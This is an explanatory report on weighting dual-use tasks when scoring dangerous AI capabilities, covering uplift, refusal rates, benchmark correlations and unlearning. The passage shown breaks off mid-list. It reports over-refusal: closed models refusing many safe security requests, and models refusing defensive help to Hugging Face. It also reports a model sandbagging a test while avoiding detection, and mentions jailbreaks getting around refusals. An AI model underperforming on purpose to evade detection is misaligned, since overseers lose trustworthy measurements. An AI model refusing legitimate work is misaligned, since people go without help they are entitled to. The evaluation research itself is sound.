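# Weighting dual-use tasks when measuring dangerous AI capabilities

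## What a risk-weighted score is and why dual-use skills make it hard to read

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff, and often a government institute, test whether the model could help someone do serious harm. They give it tasks such as breaking into a practice network or planning a laboratory procedure. Some tasks matter far more than others, so evaluators who want a single score for danger weight each task by how much harm success could cause. The score is hard to interpret when the tasks test skills that can prevent harm as well as cause it, as many of the most important skills in computer security and biology can.

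OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes pre-release tests of Astra, a model that had become better at finding flaws in software. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had already encountered some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

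Evaluators could disagree about how finding those two flaws should affect Astra's danger score. One could raise it, since a criminal with the same model could have found and used them. Another could lower it, since the maintainers can now fix two flaws that a criminal might have found later. A third might leave it unchanged, on the ground that well-funded attackers find flaws like these anyway. OpenAI scored Astra higher, rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level and a first for any of its models. But a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that such advances can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks.

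### From tasks to a single number

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks on which evaluators score models. Each task has a task weight, w, which sets how much success on that task counts in the overall score. The share of the model's attempts that succeed is its success rate, p. The risk-weighted score S is then

S = Σ w · p

where Σ is the sum over all the tasks in the suite, and the weights are meant to reflect possible harm.

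In an invented suite of three tasks, finding a flaw in a program has weight 2, turning the flaw into a working attack has weight 5, and writing a patch that repairs it has weight 0. The old model succeeds on 40%, 10% and 30% of its attempts, so S = 2 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3 = 1.3. The new model finds flaws 70% of the time and is otherwise the same, so its score is 1.9. The choice of weights determined in advance how this improvement would affect the score. When p rises on one task, S changes by w times the rise, so it increases if w is positive, stays the same if w is zero, and falls if w is negative. If the new model also wrote good patches 90% of the time, its score would still be 1.9 because patching has weight 0. The dispute about Astra is therefore about the sign and size of a weight.

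Scores used in practice are usually slightly more complex. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields, from chemistry to law, and gives each a hazard level H from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses the question and 1 if it answers. Each answer is rated from 1 to 4 on how executable it is (E) and from 1 to 4 on how much it adds to what the public can already look up (N). The harm score of one response is H × R × (E + N) / 8. H is the weight, and R × (E + N) / 8 roughly corresponds to the success rate.

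Small choices in such a formula matter. Because it adds E and N, an answer that a reader could follow step by step but could also have found with a search engine (E = 4, N = 1) still gets five eighths of the maximum for its question. Someone who thinks that only new danger matters would want it to score much lower. When three PhD candidates checking the score rated answers for overall harm, they agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). When they rated executability and novelty separately, agreement rose to 0.81 and 0.77. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to raters weighting the two differently when they judged overall harm. If they are right, a fair amount of expert disagreement about danger comes from differences in weighting.

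### Dual use, uplift and the kinds of weight

A dual-use capability is a skill that people can use to cause serious harm, but also to prevent it or do other valuable work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, covers both uses in its definitions. Its cybersecurity category includes help with both defence and offence, and its biological category includes skills that can lead to cures but also make weapons easier to build.

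Virology raises the same problem as software. A vaccine developer and someone who wants to make a weapon both have to grow viruses, alter them and work out why a cell culture has died. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A model that does well at this could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon, and its score would be the same in either case.

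Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = performance of the person with AI / performance of the person alone

The person working alone may still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A U of 1 means that the model added nothing, and a U of 5 means that the person did five times as well with the model. If the person alone would have scored zero, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning flag because the model has given someone an ability they did not have. The ratio is easy to understand, but it does not itself measure harm. Going from a 0.1% chance of success to 0.5% gives the same U as going from 15% to 75%.

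The three kinds of weight differ in which harms and benefits they count. A gross harm weight counts the harm a skill could do and ignores any benefit. A marginal harm weight counts only the harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A net harm weight subtracts expected benefit from expected harm, so it can be negative. For Astra's flaw-finding, a gross weight raises the score, a marginal weight raises it only to the extent that the model outperforms the tools attackers already have, and a net weight could raise or lower it.

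OpenAI's framework uses the marginal idea in places. It tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", and it judges help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021. The choice of baseline matters because a 2026 model that adds nothing beyond what 2025 models offered can still add a great deal compared with 2021.

### What the success rate measures

Besides the weights, the formula uses p, which is also hard to interpret because a test can measure capability (what a model can do), willingness (what it agrees to do) or real-world effect (what people achieve with it). These three differ more often than one might expect.

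Testers turn off a model's refusals to measure its capability. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models had to find their own way into a realistic company network with no planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI adds that the results do not reflect how the models perform for the public, with safeguards on.

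Willingness depends on training and on the filters around a model, and it can fall as capability rises. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A suite that tested only the released products could well have shown danger falling from Sol to Astra, even though capability jumped. Willingness can also vary by customer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged by OpenAI as high-risk.

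A low score may reflect refusal rather than inability. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks it attempts but refuses four out of five. Its success rate is 0.18, the same as that of a weaker model that attempts every task and solves 18% of them. If someone finds a reliable way around the refusals, the first model's success rate rises to 0.9, while the weaker model's stays at 0.18.

The obvious remedy is to count refusals and correct answers separately, as *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) did with 430 security tasks. Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal. The three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, rarely refused anything and had the highest rates of confirmed success, 59% to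 64% on risky requests. These results do not show that the closed models are worse at hacking.

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked leading models for help with critical defensive work after OpenAI agents had broken into its systems during a test. Saebo and colleagues recount that the models refused and the company switched to open-weight ones.

Refusals offer little reassurance in an open-weight model, since users can train them away. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for assessing such models by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them through further training. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test. Astra succeeded when OpenAI pushed it to do this while avoiding detection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats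 capabilities and the propensity to use them as separate things to assess, and holds that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. A high score with safeguards off is therefore good evidence that a model has a skill, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

Measuring real-world effect requires human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing a person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, so that an evaluator can tell whether the person gained anything and whether the model was doing all the work. The results depend heavily on where the task ends. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering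 a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, an evaluator would have recorded a large effect if the task ended with writing the protocol, but not if it required doing the experiment.

A skill can also matter less than it seems because something else limits attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords or money. ChatGPT could write such emails from late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another group's count fell sharply that year, which it attributed to the closure of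 a free provider of web addresses. The difficulty of writing the emails was probably never what limited attackers. These figures are old and are weak evidence about models that can carry out a whole intrusion by themselves, but they are a good reason not to treat p as a measure of harm.

### What the weights have to deliver

How good the weights need to be depends on what someone will do with the score.

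Doubling every weight leaves a ranking of models unchanged, but changing one weight relative to another can change the ranking. Suppose model A finds flaws 80% of the time and turns them into attacks 10% of the time, while model B manages 30% on both. With a weight of 2 for finding flaws and 5 for attacks, both models score 2.1. If the attack weight is 4 instead, A looks more dangerous; if it is 6, B does. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not combine its measures into a total. It reports what a model knows, how well it holds out under pressure and how harmful its answers are when it gives in, and it compares models on each separately because the three have different units. In its tests, models with similar knowledge differed a good deal in how well they held out, which a single total can hide.

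A trigger for safeguards needs an absolute level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development too. OpenAI decides which level a model has reached by comparing the evidence with a written description of each level, not by adding up a weighted score. In August 2026, it went public about Astra even though it could say only that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities.

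Rough weights may be good enough for a trigger, as long as they put a model on the correct side of the threshold. The experts who graded requests for Saebo and colleagues used four levels of risk, based on how close a correct answer would bring someone to a working attack. Pairs of experts chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. A finely graded ranking built on such judgements would be less reliable than a yes-or-no decision.

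It is harder to base a decision about who gets access on S, because S doesn't describe the people who would use the model. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced security skills to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This is differential access, in which some users, such as vetted defenders, get capabilities that others do not. To justify it, an evaluator has to know what each group would do with the model, and success rates don't measure that.

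### The questions, in order

Anyone weighting a task such as flaw-finding or a virology protocol should first ask whether the harmful and valuable skills are separable. Separability is the degree to which one can measure or remove the harmful skill without also measuring or removing the valuable one. If attack skill can be cleanly separated from repair skill, the weight can go on the attack tasks and most of the difficulty disappears.

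If it doesn't, the evaluator needs to know whether attackers or defenders gain more from the shared skill, and by how much. It makes sense to choose which harm counts only after that, because a marginal weight requires an estimate of what attackers could already do, and a net weight requires an estimate of what defenders would gain. A weight on the task also doesn't account for who the user is, though a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might type the same request.

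## Checking whether harmful and beneficial scores move together across models

One way to test separability is to score many models on a hazardous suite and a beneficial suite, then compare the two rankings. If some models rank near the top on one and near the bottom on the other, the suites measure at least partly different skills. If the rankings match, a high risk-weighted score may reflect little more than general capability.

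The usual measure of agreement is a correlation, which is 1 when the suites agree perfectly, 0 when they have no relation and −1 when they rank the models in opposite orders. In practice it is nearly always high, partly because AI models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Combining tasks into suites can also raise the correlation, so two suites can agree closely even when the individual tasks in them agree only loosely.

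### Why two suites usually agree

Suppose each model has a single level of general capability, g, that helps it on every task. This is the general capability factor, the one statistical dimension that explains most of the differences between models. Each task also calls for something of its own. If an evaluator rescales the scores on each task to have mean 0 and variance 1 across models, a model's score on task i is

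x_i = λg + √(1 − λ²) · e_i

Here λ is the task's loading (its correlation with g), and e_i is the residual, the part of the score that g doesn't explain. Both g and e_i have mean 0 and variance 1, and the residuals are independent of g and of each other. Any two tasks share only g, so their scores have correlation λ².

Now add up k hazardous tasks to get a total H, and k different beneficial tasks to get a total B. Every task contributes the same g, so g builds up. The residuals partly cancel, because a given model will be luckier on some tasks than on others. This gives

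covariance of H and B = k²λ²

variance of H = variance of B = k²λ² + k(1 − λ²)

The correlation is the first divided by the second:

r = kλ² / (kλ² + 1 − λ²)

With λ = 0.8 and ten tasks in each suite, r = 6.4 / (6.4 + 0.36) = 0.95. With λ = 0.5, any two tasks correlate at only 0.25, and g explains a quarter of the variation on each. The suites still correlate at 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.75) = 0.77, and with 50 tasks in each they would reach 0.94. The formula doesn't depend on what the tasks are about. A long suite of virology questions and a long suite of tax-law questions would correlate just as strongly if the loadings were the same, so a high correlation is weak evidence that two suites require the same skills.

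Changing the task weights has little effect on the correlation between hazardous and beneficial scores. A suite with unequal weights w tracks g as well as a shorter suite of m = (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted tasks would. Suppose an evaluator gives one of the ten hazardous tasks a weight of 5 and leaves the other nine at 1. Then m is about 5.8, and with λ = 0.8 the correlation with the beneficial suite falls from 0.95 to 0.93. Putting all the weight on a single hazardous task lowers it to 0.78, and in this model no choice of positive weights can lower it further.

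The choice of weights can still change the order of closely ranked models or whether a model crosses a threshold, but positive weights can't make a suite measure a specifically harmful skill if its tasks mostly measure general capability.

An evaluator can remove g by giving the beneficial tasks negative weights. Subtracting the beneficial average from the hazardous average cancels g exactly and leaves only residuals. With ten tasks in each suite and λ = 0.8, the difference varies across models about a third as much as either average does. If the residuals are independent, the difference reflects only what is specific to those 20 tasks, and a different 20 would rank the models differently. Subtracting is informative only if the hazardous tasks share something besides g.

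### The correlations in practice

The best-known application of this test to hazardous knowledge is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which is now old. It tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety were really measuring capability. It took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks and used their first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, as each model's capability score. This component captured 70.8% of the variance. The paper then measured how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark followed their ranking by capability.

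Three of those benchmarks came from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Their correlations with capability were −87.5% for biosecurity, −81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity. More capable models knew more hazardous material, and the correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. The scores correlated about as strongly with the amount of computing power used in training, at between −83.0% and −91.1%.

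The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, which implies a λ of about 0.82 in the one-factor formula. Another general benchmark should then correlate with a composite of 12 others at roughly 81%. The three hazardous tests correlated at that level or slightly above it, so testing knowledge of pathogens and hacking ranked these models about as another general exam would have.

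The method can also find weaker correlations. When Ren and colleagues measured how well models resisted jailbreaks, the correlations with capability were only −28% to −43%. Models' willingness to help with harm was much less correlated with their general capability than their knowledge was.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, repeats the exercise on a larger scale. Ai2 fitted a statistical model to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark measured. The fit produced two dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. WMDP had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and a statistically insignificant 0.21 with safety. This is good support for the older result, but all 100 models came out by March 2025, so it provides little evidence about models that can carry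 out an intrusion by themselves.

The same pattern appears among benchmarks in general. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its summary gives 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as maths and coding. (Its methods note reverses these two figures, and some pairs share only five models, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.) With correlations this high across subjects, a correlation between a hazardous test and a benign one is unsurprising.

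Other researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could produce the observed correlations. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) from a July 2026 public leaderboard. Only one factor was stronger than those that random data of the same size would produce. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

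In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight for technical reasons, and tested whether benchmarks labelled as measuring the same ability agreed more than those labelled as measuring different abilities. For knowledge and reasoning, they didn't, and a single underlying ability predicted models' answers to individual questions about as well as two separate ones. Evaluators who label one suite "offensive" and another "defensive" could easily find the same thing.

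### Release dates and second dimensions

Some of this agreement arises because newer models are usually better at everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank models similarly when the comparison spans many years. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Those two are easy to rank, but models released in the same month are much harder to rank, and their order on hazardous tasks could differ from their order on beneficial ones.

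Zhu tried to measure the effect by removing the release-date trend from every benchmark. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. The general factor is clearly related to release date, but it is uncertain how much of the factor reflects release date alone.

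Model size also inflates correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was largely a proxy for size, and that a statistical model that separated size from capability fitted the scores better. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. That is a large drop for single tasks, but in the formula above, a λ² of 0.48 still gives a correlation of 0.90 between two suites of ten tasks. Scores on two long suites would probably still be highly correlated after correcting for date and size.

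Desai and colleagues also repeated their analysis separately on models from before and after October 2024, and their findings held in both groups. But their tasks were all single questions and answers, so the check doesn't cover long agentic tasks such as breaking into a network.

Another objection is that the data sometimes contain a second dimension. In Ai2's analysis, it was safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, reports three dimensions: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These dimensions are real, but they mostly describe how models behave and don't show that a model can have a harmful skill without the beneficial one.

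There is also some evidence of a second dimension in skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a first component that captured about half the variance in a large set of scores, and a much smaller, borderline significant second one. Models that scored high on the second component were good at multi-step computer-use tasks and comparatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Most were Anthropic's Claude models, and Epoch AI attributes the pattern to what Anthropic chose to work on.

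Zhu found something similar by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the rest. For four benchmarks of economically useful work, an overall average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was statistically clear with the linear methods, which predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees the three factors did worse than the average. A test for distinct factors can therefore miss a little extra structure.

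Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used far more data, covering over 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They compared several structures and preferred one in which performance on each question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose strongly with model size. The factor specific to following instructions did not, and depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Developers can therefore change at least one fairly narrow ability without changing everything else. Neither Hardy and colleagues nor Zhu included hazardous tasks, so we don't yet know whether harmful skill is a narrow ability of that kind.

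### Which tasks still tell models apart

The formula and most of the studies treat a benchmark as one score, but some of its questions are far more informative than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is, how difficult each question is, and how sharply each question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A question is most informative about a test-taker who has an even chance of getting it right, and gives almost no information about one who is nearly certain to get it right or wrong.

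In the standard version, the information a question gives is a² · p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The information is 0.25a² when p is 0.5, but only about 0.02a², less than a tenth as much, when p is 0.98. An evaluator may weight a question heavily because the knowledge in it is dangerous, but if current models almost always answer it correctly, it will do very little to tell them apart.

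Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method at RAND, an American research organisation, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative, while a smaller group still separates models. Recent performance gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks.

Suppose every recent model passes the same 80 of 100 hazardous tasks. Those 80 can produce a strong correlation between the hazardous and beneficial suites if the sample includes old models, because old models fail them and everything else. But they don't distinguish recent models from one another, so the ranking of those models depends on the other 20 tasks. The evaluator would do better to correlate scores on those 20 with beneficial scores, using only recent models.

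Other work suggests that this lopsidedness is common. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that most questions in the biology part of WMDP separate models poorly, though a few separate them very well. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* had already noted that publicly described biology benchmarks tended to saturate quickly, meaning that top models approached the maximum score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a factor analysis of 39 models, points out that scores on a saturated benchmark no longer vary, so the benchmark can't inform the analysis. General factors estimated in 2024 and 2026 may therefore rest on quite different tasks.

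The gains in the RAND result could be concentrated in hard tasks because models had no room left to improve on the easy ones, rather than because harmful biology skill is growing faster than other biology skill. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to compare the gains with those on benign biology tasks of equal difficulty. If both rose together, the gains on the hard hazardous tasks would reflect a general improvement in biology.

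### Removing general capability first

A better test is whether scores on hazardous tasks still correlate with one another after controlling for general capability. Desai and colleagues propose a version of this test as future work, because their own comparisons didn't account for a dominant general dimension.

1. Score many models on hazardous tasks, on beneficial tasks from the same field, and on a broad set of tasks from other fields.
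2. Estimate g from the other fields only, so that the hazardous tasks don't help to define it.
3. Use g and release date to predict each model's score on every hazardous and beneficial task, and keep the residual, the actual score minus the prediction.
4. Correlate the residuals of the hazardous tasks with one another, and then with the residuals of the beneficial tasks.

If the residuals of the hazardous tasks are uncorrelated, the tasks share only general capability, and a hazardous suite is an expensive way to measure it. If the residuals correlate with one another but not with those of the beneficial tasks, the hazardous tasks share a specifically hazardous skill that weighting can isolate. If they correlate equally strongly with both, the models differ in something like overall skill in virology, and the dual-use problem remains.

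This test can find a skill that comparing rankings would miss. For example, ten hazardous tasks might load 0.8 on g, as before, and 0.3 on a separate hazardous skill that the beneficial tasks don't need. The two suites would still correlate at 0.89, which most people would read as proof that the skills are inseparable. But after g is removed, the hazardous tasks would correlate with one another at 0.3² / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25, rather than the 0 expected if there were no separate skill.

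Detecting a correlation of 0.25 takes a fair number of models. With 26 models, as in the Ren study, two unrelated tasks will show a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in 20. With 100 models, that threshold falls to about ±0.20. Averaging over many pairs of tasks helps, but adding near-copies of models already in the sample does not. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are.

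The residuals of hazardous tasks can also correlate for reasons unrelated to harm. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than the ability it was supposed to measure, especially when another AI model did the grading. If an AI judge grades all the hazardous tasks and the beneficial ones are multiple choice, the hazardous tasks' residuals may correlate because of the judge. The evaluator should therefore use the same mix of formats in both suites and turn off refusals, which could have the same effect.

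Cybersecurity already has a rough version of this comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one general score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Because it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch AI built a separate cyber index. *Domain-specific ECI* describes this index, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks and reports results on the same scale. A model with a cyber score of 160 and a general score of 155 is better at cybersecurity than its general capability would suggest.

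Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of the index, with about 15 benchmarks, and estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A model that was ahead of trend on everything would also be ahead on cyber, so checking whether cyber skill has outpaced other skills requires the gap between a model's cyber and general scores.

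The index can show that a model is unusually good at security, but not whether it is better at attack than at defence. Only one of its benchmarks was explicitly about defence, and most of the others tested whether a model could exploit flaws. The index also can't reveal a slow divergence from general capability over the years, because Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Epoch AI found that the jump was clear for exploiting known flaws but uncertain for finding new ones, which suggests that cyber skill involves more than one ability.

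### Differences between models and skills within one

All these tests compare models with one another, so they give only limited evidence about whether a single model could lose its hazardous capabilities and keep its beneficial ones. Hazardous and beneficial scores could rise together across models because developers with more data and computing power improve both, even if the two kinds of capability can be separated within one model.

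Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of the general factor that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can only raise or lower all of its skills together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI treats the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at maths.

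If the correlation is contingent, a developer could leave out the training that teaches virus engineering and lose little else, even if the two kinds of score had correlated at 0.95 across every model ever built. If the correlation is deep, the same attempt would either fail or damage the model's other abilities. More leaderboard data won't settle which is closer to the truth, because nearly every model on a leaderboard comes from a developer that was trying to improve everything at once. Settling it requires removing the hazardous skills from a single model and measuring which other abilities decline.

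## Checking whether dangerous knowledge can be removed while useful knowledge stays

The second test of separability is to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, or train one that never acquires it, and measure what else gets worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the models with and without this knowledge have the same design and nearly the same training, so differences between developers can't explain the result.

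If a developer can easily remove the hazardous knowledge and keep the useful knowledge, a heavy task weight does users little harm, because the developer can lower the risk-weighted score and still offer a useful model. If removing the hazardous knowledge also removes the useful knowledge, the same weight in effect penalizes usefulness.

Most of the tests in this work are multiple-choice questions with four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. It helps to count only the knowledge above that level:

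L = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

L is 0 if the model loses nothing and 1 if it is reduced to guessing. An L near 1 on hazardous questions and near 0 on the benign questions closest to them would be good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are separable. A removal that falls short of this is weaker evidence that they aren't, since the method may have been too crude.

### WMDP and its neighbours

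Much of this research relies on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge whose scores closely follow general capability. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 4,157 questions on biology, computer security and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Publishing real weapons knowledge would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about its precursors, neighbours and components instead. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones. Cyberweapons have components such as a payload and a way to spread, and the experts asked about the mainly offensive ones. Chemistry topics such as synthesis range from harmless to very sensitive, and the experts wrote questions near the boundary.

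The experts also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after researchers removed the dangerous knowledge, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the withheld ones. The public questions also cover some plainly useful knowledge. Of the 1,520 biology questions, 345 are about viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues included them because they thought wide public access to this knowledge would add little value and could do harm.

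Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. The WMDP paper's method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), prompts the model as a novice and then as an expert in a subject such as penetration testing, and compares its internal activity in the two cases. Further training then pushes the model's activity on hazardous text in the novice direction, while a penalty discourages changes to its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

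Li and colleagues applied this to two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They checked for damage to useful knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Scores are given as percentages, before and after unlearning. An L slightly above 1 means the model scored lower after unlearning than random guessing would.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | L | Yi-34B | L |
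|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 0.89 | 76.3 → 30.9 | 0.88 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 1.08 | 56.6 → 27.7 | 0.91 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 0.02 | 88.2 → 81.9 | 0.10 |
| Hazardous computer security (WMDP) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 1.01 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 0.80 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 0.34 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 0.64 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 0.12 | 67.0 → 52.0 | 0.36 |
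| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 0.04 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 0.08 |

Both models lost nearly all their knowledge of introductory virology but kept most of their knowledge of college biology. The loss spread further in computing, at least in the larger model, which lost about a third of its above-chance knowledge of general computer science.

Some of this was due to the method, which protected only Wikipedia text, so nothing in the training indicated which virology to keep. The same thing happened with law, which isn't hazardous. When Li and colleagues used the method to remove it, accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. But they also tried protecting benign text from the same field as the hazardous text, and the method worked less well because the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose. This hints that hazardous and useful knowledge do overlap.

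### Leaving the text out of training

Unlearning may also hide knowledge that is still in the model. Filtering avoids this problem because the hazardous text never enters the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without such text. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from the biology papers behind WMDP. A strict version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version ran the flagged documents through a small classifier model and kept those classified as harmless.

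The measured effect of the strict filter depends on the question format. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, an L of only 0.42. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the original WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so some of what looks like hazardous knowledge is probably test-taking strategy.

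Performance elsewhere fell only slightly. The MMLU average dropped from 44.9% to 43.2% under the strict filter, but only to 44.8% when the classifier kept harmless documents in the final stage of training. If the difference between 43.2% and 44.8% is more than noise, most of the loss came from removing harmless text by mistake, which a better filter could avoid.

The benign biology test is less reassuring. It consisted of high-school and college biology, but O'Brien and colleagues left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with WMDP. Performance on virology had collapsed in the earlier unlearning experiment, and without virology questions this test could not have shown a similar collapse.

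A document can also be mostly harmless but contain one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and biology as a proxy for related harmless knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more biology knowledge than removing whole documents.

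The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, while Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on biology questions. This is the cleanest separation of two neighbouring subjects in any of these language-model studies. But medicine and biology are both large subjects with a lot of their own text, and a narrow hazardous topic may be less distinct from its neighbours.

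### Confining the knowledge, or marking it

Filters make mistakes because labelling billions of documents accurately is expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, left the text in and controlled where the model stored what it learned from it. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology:

1. On articles labelled as biology, training changes only the reserved part.
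2. On a sample of articles about other subjects, the researchers switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. On all other articles, the whole network trains normally.
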